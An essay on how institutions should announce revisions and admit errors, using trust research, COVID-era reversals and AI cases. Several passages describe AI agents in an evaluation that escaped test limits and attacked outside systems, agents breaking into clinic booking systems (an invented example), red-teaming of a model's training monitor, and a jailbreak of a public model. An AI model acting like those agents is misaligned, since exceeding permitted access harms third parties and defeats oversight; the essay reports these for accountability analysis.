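Research on courtroom witnesses helps explain why confident speakers lose more credibility when they are wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) argues that listeners judge whether a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. When the key witness made no mistake, students found her more credible if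 she was absolutely sure than if she admitted doubt. When she said the thief left an hour and a half earlier than the victim reported, students found her less credible if she was sure.

In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and a hesitant one. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had misremembered what they were doing earlier that day. Then they found the hesitant witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness's certainty was not a reliable sign of accuracy. The researchers warn confident speakers that one error can cast doubt on everything else they have said.

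In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people's credibility depends on whether they had good grounds for believing what they said. This is encouraging by the standard of warranted trust, because it suggests that readers can forgive an honest error and punish a reckless claim. Institutions therefore need to give the reason for a revision, because without it readers cannot tell whether the first statement was reasonable at the time.

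A similar effect occurred in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, where participants worked with an automated adviser that later gave bad advice. Initial trust was about the same whether or not the adviser included a measure of uncertainty. After the error, trust was 0.43 points higher in the adviser that had included one.

Hedging everything would spare an institution from being confidently wrong, as it spares a witness in an experiment with a single transcript. But an evaluator that calls every finding uncertain over many incidents, and turns out right nearly every time, is also badly calibrated. Its readers will learn to ignore its hedges, including the ones that matter.

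Changing a statement and being wrong are also separate failings, and weather forecasters sometimes have to risk one to avoid the other. Suppose a forecaster predicts two inches of snow for Friday, and on Thursday the models point to six. She can change the forecast and look inconsistent, or keep it and probably be wrong. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested how each affects trust in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), in which people used snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. Changes in the forecast lowered trust, but inaccuracy lowered it more. A forecaster who keeps an outdated forecast to look consistent will therefore probably lose more trust than if she had changed it.

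Delaying a correction is more tempting after an AI incident than in weather forecasting, because no snowfall arrives within days to expose the error. An evaluator that learns of 38 more agents could keep quiet until its final report, and nobody outside might notice for weeks. OpenAI's first account of how it had detected its agents' activity went unrevised for 36 days. Once the error came out, the evaluator would have to explain both the error and the delay.

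There is a case for not announcing every small change. An evaluator working through logs might find 7 agents by noon, 15 by evening and 40 two days later. Three announcements would make it look more erratic than one, without helping anybody much. Publishing at fixed times mostly solves this, because the evaluator can combine the changes since its last update. The evaluator should publish sooner when a change affects what people ought to do, for example when it learns from new logs that the agents used a password that clinics still use.

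### Why the old claim lingers

Even people who accept a revision may keep reasoning from the claim it replaced, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual experiment. Participants read a series of short reports about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws that claim. When asked afterward what could have caused the explosions, many participants still mention the liquids. Corrections usually reduce reliance on the withdrawn claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it.

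The set-up is useful here because it resembles an incident investigation more than a campaign of lies. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect appears even in people who have been warned that false information persists and in people who demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting does not explain it. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory in which the correction and the old information both stay in memory, a reminder of the event can activate both, and they compete.

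Estimates of how much a withdrawn claim still influences people differ widely. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05, or a Cohen's d of about 0.1. Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017) combined eight research reports and found a large one, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. With estimates this far apart, nobody can predict how strongly "two agents" would continue to influence people after a revision to forty.

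Some corrections reduce the effect more than others. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) found that people relied less on a withdrawn cause when the correction supplied another one. If investigators say only that the liquids were not there, readers have no other explanation for the fire and keep the old one. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well after a delay, after the claim had been repeated many times, and when the original source was credible. An evaluator is therefore well placed to correct its own claim, but its credibility makes the claim harder to correct, as does each day of news coverage that repeats it.

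An evaluator often has to withdraw an explanation before it has another. Suppose it announced that an engineer had left a password in the agent's instructions, then found that the instructions contained none. If it says only "The password did not come from the engineer," readers are left without an explanation. It can add, "The agent either guessed it or found it in another system, and we are checking both," which tells readers the remaining possibilities without claiming to know which is right.

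Correcting a false accusation may take more work than correcting a false reassurance. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports an experiment in which positive false claims lost their influence after a correction, but negative ones kept some. The corrections worked equally well on both, but the negative claims had shifted people's attitudes further to begin with, so some of their effect remained. If an evaluator has wrongly linked a company to a break-in, as some readers of Hugging Face's first reconstruction might have linked Modal, changing the sentence is therefore not enough. The evaluator should name the company in the revision and state plainly what the company did not do.

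The layout of a correction seems to have a limited effect on how well it works. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that began with the false claim to those that began with the facts, and found that the order made little difference. The institution can therefore choose an order for other reasons. Many people will see only the headline, so the new finding belongs there.

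### A revision notice in six parts

A revision notice should cover what the institution said and when, what it says now, what prompted the change, what still stands, what readers should do and what may change next. Nobody has tested this list as a whole. The evidence for its parts varies in quality, and some parts are based mainly on common sense.

In an invented case, an evaluator announced on a Monday that it had found two AI agents that had broken into the booking systems of three clinics. By Thursday it has found forty. Its notice might read:

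> Thursday 5 March, 4 p.m. We have now found that at least forty AI agents took part in the clinic break-ins. On Monday 2 March we wrote, "We have found two agents that entered the booking systems of three clinics. We are still waiting for some of the logs." Those logs, from the second of the developer's two data centres, arrived on Wednesday and show 38 more agents working on the same task. The developer supplied the logs from both centres, and we have not checked either set against the originals. The break-ins ended on 27 February. The count has risen because we found more of the agents that took part, not because the agents have multiplied since then. The number of clinics is still three. We have looked for signs that the agents copied patients' records and have found none so far. We still advise clinics that use this booking agent to keep it switched off. On Monday we also advised them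 to change the passwords of two accounts, and we now advise them to change the password of every account the agent could use. Patients do not need to do anything. We have read about half of the new logs. The number of agents will probably rise (55–80%), and the number of clinics might. We do not yet know how the agents divided up the work. We will publish again at noon on Monday 9 March, or sooner if our advice changes.

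The opening avoids "forty agents, up from two" because that would suggest the incident was growing, which is how many people misread the higher rating for Fukushima. It also avoids "forty agents, not two" because Monday's statement was true. The evaluator had found two agents and had mentioned the missing logs. If the evaluator had written "only two agents took part", the notice would have to admit that the evaluator was at fault.

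Quoting the old sentence exactly lets a clinic manager or a journalist recognise the version in her notes. A paraphrase such as "our earlier, lower estimate" is less embarrassing for the institution but leaves her to work out whether she has the outdated figure. The quotation may slightly weaken belief in the new number, if Rafkin and colleagues' result applies here, but that seems acceptable in order to reach the people who still believe the old one.

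Readers need to know the reason for a revision to judge whether it was justified, and not all revisions are. In 2025 the CDC changed its public information on vaccines and autism from reflecting the scientific consensus to stressing uncertainty, although the research on the question is fairly clear. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reported an experiment on this change with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which even subtle differences in wording affected how people saw both vaccines and the authorities. A revision can therefore shift opinion even when no good evidence supports it. An institution that must fill in "what changed our mind" will find it harder to publish such a revision, or at least readers will more easily notice that the entry is empty.

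The notice lists the findings that still stand because one error can make readers doubt the others. The confident witness in the accident experiment lost credibility over a mistake about an unrelated matter, and readers who learn that the number of agents was twenty times too low may reasonably wonder about the number of clinics. But the evaluator should list only findings it has rechecked against the new logs. If it copies the rest of Monday's statement into the notice without checking it, it may have to withdraw that too.

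For many readers, only the advice will matter. A patient doesn't need to know whether two agents or forty got into her clinic's calendar, and telling her she has nothing to do saves her from working that out herself. The notice ends with a small forewarning, specific enough for anyone to check on Monday.

### What a silent edit does

Suppose the evaluator had instead edited Monday's web page on Thursday afternoon, changing "two" to "forty" without updating the date. New readers would get the right number. Clinic managers who had read the page on Monday would have no reason to check it again, so they would change two passwords and leave the rest. A journalist who had quoted the original page accurately would seem to have made the number up.

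The edit would also falsify the record of what the evaluator knew. A page dated Monday that gives the number as forty implies that the evaluator had counted forty agents by Monday. Lawyers might later use the page to ask why the evaluator had not warned more clinics that day. An institution that hides a revision to protect its reputation could therefore create false evidence that it delayed a warning.

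An institution that silently edits an assessment risks losing more trust than if it had announced the change. Let c be the trust it loses by announcing a revision, C the trust it loses if someone discovers a silent edit, and q the chance of discovery. A silent edit loses qC on average, which is less than c only when q < c / C. If a discovered edit loses four times as much trust as an announcement, editing silently is worse on average whenever the chance of discovery exceeds one in four. Nobody has measured C for an AI evaluator, but it is probably large because a hidden change casts doubt on the institution's honesty. The chance of discovery is also high when journalists are following a story, as one was when Hugging Face edited its reconstruction in July.

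This calculation favours announcing a change only when someone might notice a silent edit. For an obscure technical report, q may be close to zero, and the calculation would then favour the silent edit. That edit would still fail the standard of warranted trust, because readers would keep giving the institution credit for a first assessment it no longer believed.

A workable rule is to announce any change that could alter what a reader believes or does, and to keep every earlier version available at a stable address so that others can check how the institution applied the rule. Fixing a spelling mistake or a broken link doesn't need a notice. The evaluator should put the new notice at the top of the old page and in a separate post. It should also send the notice directly to the clinics and to journalists who published the earlier number, because they are the most likely to repeat it.

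### Anthropic's changelog of April 2026

In one real revision, Anthropic did much of this in a few lines but also left much out. On 7 April 2026 it published a report on the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, might take harmful actions on its own. Three days later it revised the report and added a dated changelog on the page before the table of contents.

The most important entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concerns red-teaming, in which testers deliberately tried to defeat the system that monitors the model's behaviour during training. The revised text makes clear that they tested "one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system", and clarifies which datasets they used. Another entry narrows some statements about future risk, which had appeared to cover every way a later model might go wrong, to problems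 like those already found in Mythos Preview. The remaining two entries record that Anthropic replaced a reference to one specific evaluation with "our evaluations" and added page numbers.

The entry on red-teaming weakens the evidence without changing the test results. Testing one part of a monitoring system is useful, but it doesn't show that the whole system works. A reader who thought the testers had attacked the whole system had less reason for confidence on 10 April than on 7 April, even if the model had not changed.

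| Part of a revision notice | Anthropic's changelog of 10 April |
|---|---|
| What we said and when | Section numbers, but not the old wording |
| What we say now | Yes, in summary |
| What changed our mind | No reason |
| What stands | Nothing on whether the conclusions are the same |
| What readers should do | Nothing |
| What may change next | Nothing, though the report has a section on observations that could change its assessment |

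Some of these gaps are harmless. Few readers of a technical risk report need instructions, and a change to its wording doesn't call for a timetable of further updates. Omitting the old wording matters more, because readers without a saved copy of the earlier version can't check whether the change was a clarification, as Anthropic described it. That description is fair if the text of 7 April was merely ambiguous, but if it stated that testers had attacked the full system, the change was a correction.

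The changelog also leaves open whether the narrower test affected the report's main conclusion. The revised report still rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating may well be right, since it rests on many kinds of evidence besides this test. Anthropic presumably considered the question before republishing, and a sentence giving its answer would have been more useful to readers than the entry on page numbers.

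## Admitting the institution's own mistake

A correction is harder to publish than other revisions, because the institution has to say that it was at fault. Anthropic called its April changes clarifications, and readers without the old text could not tell whether the company had made a mistake. Officials often fear that admitting a mistake plainly will make people trust them less. The evidence is mixed, mainly because researchers have compared admitting an error with alternatives that differ considerably from study to study.

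### Whether an admission costs trust

The most encouraging experiments are in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), in which 337 German-speaking people read an invented interview with a psychologist about one of his old studies. In one version he volunteered that the results were "probably not quite right" because the study had weaknesses, and in the other he said it had none. Readers rated the self-critical psychologist 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for integrity and benevolence, on a scale from 1 to 6, and no lower for expertise.

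That comparison could not show whether candour had helped or overconfidence had hurt, so the researchers ran another experiment with a neutral version in which the psychologist didn't mention doubts. Readers' ratings of his integrity and benevolence averaged 4.23 when he denied any doubt, 4.79 when he said nothing and 5.00 when he called his findings preliminary. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the denial mostly explains the effect. With 288 readers spread over three versions, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss of up to about 0.2 points in perceived expertise.

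Calling a finding preliminary is a mild admission, and nobody in the interview had been harmed by relying on the psychologist's work. Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted overgeneralising some results. Readers then thought him less expert, but more honest and better-intentioned. The researchers suggest that their psychologist seemed to have learned something since his study, while the blogger seemed to have made a careless mistake he might repeat. An evaluator that miscounts its logs is more like the blogger, because its mistake can also seem careless and likely to recur.

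Scientists' behaviour towards colleagues who get things wrong is also mildly encouraging. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) followed 45,039 earlier papers by scientists who had each had a single paper retracted, and compared them with papers that had been gaining citations at the same pace. When someone else had reported the error, citations to the scientist's earlier work fell by 4.7% a year in the first two years and by 12.5% a year after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, there was no detectable loss. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations, whoever had reported the error.

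This is close to what warranted trust requires, but honesty may not be the only cause. Lu and colleagues point out that authors may be more willing to report innocent errors than shameful ones, so their peers could be forgiving them because the error was innocent rather than because they reported it.

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) did find that retracting a false story lowered people's trust in the news outlet that published it, although the retraction corrected their beliefs better than a third party's questioning did. Participants saw simulated Twitter feeds in which an outlet had published a false story about the Islamic State group, followed by the outlet's retraction, a third party questioning the story, both or neither. Two-thirds of the 2,862 participants were aged 25 to 44, according to MediaPost's *When The Press Slips Up*, so older readers may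 react differently.

| Study | Sample | Admission compared with | Result of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenmüller and colleagues, first experiment | 337 readers | Insisting that the work was sound | Higher integrity; no significant difference in expertise |
| Altenmüller and colleagues, second experiment | 288 readers | Saying nothing | No significant difference |
| Lu and colleagues | 45,039 earlier papers | Someone else reporting the error | No detectable loss of citations, instead of a growing one |
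| Freitag and colleagues | 2,862 readers | Leaving the false story uncorrected | More accurate beliefs, less trust in the outlet |

In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, people who saw no correction trusted the outlet more because they did not know it had published something false. Some of the drop in trust among people who saw a correction was therefore warranted. Some of it may also have come from being reminded that falsehoods circulate, rather than from the outlet admitting its mistake. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, in which reading fact-checks of political misinformation made people trust the news less and see the media as more biased.

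An institution that finds its own error can admit it, keep quiet and risk being found out, or deny it. Admitting the error seems better than denying it, and probably better than being found out, but the institution should still expect to lose some trust when it tells people about a mistake they had not suspected.

### Apology and denial

How well an apology works depends on the accusation. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a videotaped job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some participants heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that the accountant had falsified the return to please a client. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility. The apology repaired trust better when the accusation was incompetence, and the denial did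 better when it was dishonesty.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so an accountant who gets one return wrong may well get the next one right. But people assume that an honest person would not cheat even once, so they conclude from a confession of fraud that the accountant is dishonest. An apology admits guilt and promises to do better. People give more weight to the promise after an honest mistake and to the admission after a fraud.

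This result is a poor reason for an evaluator to deny an error it has concealed. Denial worked because participants could not tell whether the accountant was guilty, and so gave some benefit of the doubt. If the charge is true, a denial is another lie, and any trust it wins is undeserved. Denial is also risky. In a further experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants later learned whether the accused was guilty. When the evidence showed guilt, they placed more trust in people who had apologised than in people who had denied the charge. Such evidence has a good chance of surfacing after an AI incident, because several organisations usually hold records.

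An institution should deny a false charge, preferably with evidence that outsiders can check. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI could answer anyone who doubted that its agents had misbehaved by pointing out that GitHub had confirmed breaches of its terms of service, which was more convincing than a more indignant denial would have been.

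Many accusations against an institution are partly true. Suppose an evaluator miscounts the agents in an incident on Monday, one of its analysts notices on Tuesday, and it publishes the correction on Friday. Critics allege a cover-up. If the evaluator apologises only for the miscount, it doesn't address why the correction took three days. It could write: "We miscounted. One of our analysts noticed on Tuesday, and we spent three days rechecking. We should have said on Tuesday that the number was in doubt. Nobody outside the team asked us to wait." The last sentence denies outside pressure, and the evaluator can include it only if it is true.

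### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Officials may also avoid admissions because they believe that lost trust rarely returns. The best-known evidence for this is in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a local nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news affected their trust much more than good news did.

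Slovic's good and bad items were not equivalent, though. People expect a nuclear plant to go a year without reported safety problems, while a cover-up by its managers is shocking. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found the asymmetry for specific events but not for general policies. In a British survey about genetically modified food, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) again found that bad news had more effect overall, but people's reactions depended on what they already thought of the technology. George Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002) found that people who already trusted those in charge of a hazard interpreted new information about them more favourably.

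Trust is therefore less fragile than Slovic's result suggests, at least among people who already have some. Trust in an institution's integrity is probably the fragile part, if Kim and colleagues are right that one lapse reveals more about honesty than about competence. This is a reason to admit a technical mistake early, before the delay makes people question the institution's honesty.

One of Slovic's good-news items did raise trust substantially. In it, the plant set up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The board could act if the managers failed, so people did not have to rely on the managers' promises alone. After a serious mistake, an AI evaluator might recover more trust by giving an outside body some power over its tests than by wording its apology well.

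### What an admission should contain

In addition to what any revision notice contains, an admission should name the fault, explain how it affects results the institution has published, report on a recheck of earlier work, and give the remedy with a date. Nobody has tested this list, or the one for revision notices, as a whole.

If an institution writes "A configuration issue arose" instead of "We left the test network connected to the internet," it hasn't named its fault, and readers can't tell whether anyone made a poor decision or what the institution would have to change.

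The institution should state the effect on published results in a separate sentence, because people may keep using old results after the news about them has faded. Lu and colleagues cite analyses which found that at least half of later citations to retracted papers still presented the original claims as valid. If a fault changes a published score, the institution should say which score and add a note to the page where people will look it up. If the fault changes nothing, the institution should say so and explain how it knows.

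A fault in one test may also be present in others. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after it went back to its old transcripts. An institution that is still rechecking its tests can report its progress, for example "we have rechecked six of our eleven hacking tests and found the same fault in one".

The date matters because people readily reward promises. In the second experiment by Altenmüller and colleagues, a researcher who intended to adopt reforms scored 4.98 for integrity and benevolence, compared with 4.38 for one who was undecided and 4.03 for one who refused. In the first experiment, a promise to adopt "some" reforms raised ratings about as much as a promise to adopt "many". An institution can therefore gain trust from a small promise that it has not yet kept. A date lets people check whether it has acted, and withdraw that trust if it hasn't.

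Announcing a remedy can also backfire. Altenmüller and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted psychology less after reading about its planned reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that researchers didn't already work that way. It would be hard to justify keeping a remedy quiet for this reason, since people may be right to be surprised.

### AISI's admission in August

AISI's account of its July incident is strongest where it names AISI's own faults. AISI admitted to the open internet access, the faulty task instructions, and the lack of any monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Without such monitoring, its general security monitoring caught the agents only after they had acted. AISI did not use the faulty instructions as an excuse, since agents had also misbehaved in runs without them.

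Other sentences soften the admission. AISI described its settings as common practice in the field, but further down it wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It therefore knew how to restrict access and had made an exception for hacking tests because the agents needed to download tools. Calling the settings "common practice" makes that exception sound less like AISI's own decision. AISI also called the test a "controlled evaluation", which is a poor description of a test in which agents were sending malicious files to strangers.

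The report does not state whether these faults affected any results AISI had already published. The faults could have raised or lowered scores. An agent that wrongly concludes a task has no permitted solution may abandon the intended route and score below its ability. An agent that finds accounts and files left by another agent gets help the testers did not intend to give. The exercise compared a new simulated network with one AISI already had, so readers had good reason to ask about earlier scores on the old network.

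AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for "comparable behaviour that may have gone unnoticed". That audit would catch other agents that had attacked outsiders, but not necessarily incorrect scores. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope.

AISI promised remedies that fit the faults: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that could block an agent during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It gave no dates, so in August outsiders had no deadline to hold it to, though AISI did describe its changes eight weeks later, on 1 October.

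### The head start in AISI's December test

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. But AISI had made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Although the models had no login credentials, AISI acknowledged that they had in effect started like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

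AISI disclosed this error along with the result, which is the best time, because nobody had yet relied on a version without the caveat. Journalists repeated the caveat. Thesis9 mentioned the head start in its opening paragraph, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) put the misconfiguration in a subheading.

AISI itself gave the error less prominence. The opening paragraphs of its post and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both warn that the models' safeguards were off, but neither mentions the extra access. In a message on X that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests. He did not mention the extra access either. Someone who read only these would know that the public versions have protections the tested ones lacked, but not that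 the tested models had skipped part of the break-in.

AISI explained the main effect of its error by comparing the models to an attacker with a foothold. The error affects some of its claims more than others. The comparison between models probably still holds, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it failed anyway. AISI also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they showed. That is reasonable for an attacker who is already inside, but not for one who starts outside, because the test never required the models to get inside unaided. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168 might also be higher if it started outside.

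The error also matters for OpenAI's safety rating. AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. One criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Security testers often assume that an attacker has a foothold, because real attackers frequently get one by stealing a password. But an attack that starts partway in may not count as end-to-end. When a published rating depends on whether it does, the institution should address that question in its admission.

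AISI's remedy is good. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside it. Thesis9's account gives no date for that version and does not mention whether AISI checked its earlier simulated networks for the same fault.

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so AISI completed 12 runs in four days and published 18 days later. Three or four more runs from the intended starting point might have given readers some idea sooner of how much the head start mattered. AISI may have noticed the error too late for that, or may no longer have had the pre-release model. Either way, it could have added a sentence beside the warning about safeguards: "Because of a mistake in our set-up, the models started with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain."

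## Reversing an order or official advice

By the time a regulator lifts an order, the people who obeyed it have already lost work, money or customers, and some will ask whether they needed to obey. Those who ignored it avoided these losses and may now look shrewd, which could make the next order harder to enforce. By contrast, when an evaluator raises its count of AI agents from two to forty, most readers only have to change what they believe.

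If a regulator restores a product without explaining why, the maker's supporters may conclude that the danger was imaginary, while the maker's critics may conclude that the regulator gave in to pressure. Both groups may trust the regulator less, and at least one will be wrong. The best measurements of how people react to reversals come from the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Mask advice

In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged Americans to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. In May 2021 it told vaccinated people they could go without masks in most places, and in July it asked them to wear masks indoors again wherever the virus was spreading fast.

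The April 2020 change in mask advice was hard to explain because Adams had combined a claim about evidence with a claim about supplies. A shortage is a reason to save masks for nurses no matter how well masks work. When the advice changed, people could not easily tell whether officials had learned something new or had earlier played down the benefits of masks to protect hospital supplies.

Surveys link changing advice with distrust. Scimex's *Conflicting health advice drives confusion, but doctors are still the most trusted* describes an analysis of survey answers from 5,842 American adults. Those who thought expert recommendations often changed or conflicted had less trust in scientists and government health agencies, but no less in doctors. The survey asked about trust in cancer information and about health recommendations in general, so it is only indirect evidence on masks.

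Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) asked 4,208 American adults in February 2022 why they trusted or distrusted public health agencies. People with lower trust mainly believed that politics had influenced the agencies' recommendations and that the recommendations were inconsistent. In later polls and focus groups by the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, and its partners, many people still did not understand why the advice had changed so much. Some suspected the changes were arbitrary or political.

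None of this proves that the reversals caused the distrust. People who already distrust the CDC may notice and remember more of its changes, and party loyalty or choice of news channel could cause them both to distrust it and to remember the changes. Asking people for their reasons doesn't solve the problem, because someone who dislikes an agency on political grounds may cite its inconsistency as a more respectable complaint. The surveys also don't include a comparison with an agency that kept its old advice after the evidence had changed, which is the comparison that matters most to an official. Gretton and colleagues' randomised experiments are better evidence that drawing attention to changes does some harm, but they measured opinions only minutes later.

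### The vaccine pauses of 2021

On 13 April 2021 American health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain, according to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. They lifted the pause ten days later. In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated Americans online to track attitudes from two weeks before the pause to three weeks after it. They counted anyone who did not intend to get vaccinated right away as hesitant.

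The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising afterwards. If the pause had frightened many people, the rise should have sped up.

That is reassuring, but the unvaccinated group the researchers were measuring shrank from 68% of all respondents before the pause to 61% after it. As willing people got vaccinated, reluctant people made up more of the group, so hesitancy could rise without anyone changing their mind. The trend also differed from the average among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, whose hesitancy had been falling before the pause, rose during it and then levelled off. In a separate survey, *Stemming the tide of distrust* classed 23% of unvaccinated respondents as strongly influenced by the pause. These people distrusted the vaccines more than others did, though they may have done so before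 the pause.

Europe offers a better comparison, because only some countries suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine for about a week with nine that kept using it. It estimated that the pause lowered the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine by 0.52 percentage points and the share with both doses by 1.49 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

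With so few countries, the study could have missed a real effect. Based on its reported p-value, the change in first doses could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about five. Vaccine was also scarce that spring, so when one person turned down a dose, someone further down the queue could take it. Uptake might therefore have held steady while confidence fell.

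Confidence did fall in opinion surveys. Jain and Lorgelly cite a YouGov poll from the week of the suspensions in which people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more likely to call the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier surveys. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspension, but the effect was mostly short-lived. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, which used answers from over 35,000 people in 28 European countries, concluded that the AstraZeneca controversy had contributed relatively little to hesitancy overall.

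A brief pause thus seems to have damaged the reputation of one vaccine more than that of vaccination as a whole. The damage to a single product matters more to AI regulators, whose orders may name one company's model. But the vaccine regulators announced which illness had worried them, examined the cases, and published a conclusion before most countries resumed using the vaccine, and an AI regulator might not do the same. Jain and Lorgelly think that the short duration and reassuring communication probably limited the harm, although their study did not test either.

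When the American agencies lifted their pause on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, they concluded that the clots were a real but rare risk, judged that the benefits outweighed it and added a warning. The warning did not reach everyone. In Salmon and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of those who had received this vaccine after the pause said that nobody had told them about the clots, although this group included only 30 people.

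### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On the evening of 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either version. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

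The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, and the public learned its contents from leaked copies. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on Bloomberg's copy, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. The licence requirement would apply "until further notice".

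Fuller explanations came from outside the department's official channels. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round Fable 5's safeguards), and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*).

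Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It called the order a "misunderstanding". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, according to iTnews' article of the same title.

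On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what specific criteria would lead him to rescind the order, who would decide, and when. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asked for a reply by 26 June. On that date Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" and said he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

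Fable 5 stayed off, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. A sensible explanation for restoring Mythos 5 sooner is that officials had chosen who could use it. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5, so its users had no indication of what they were waiting for.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In his third letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government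 standoff* that Lutnick also confirmed the decision on X and described two weeks of work with the company. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

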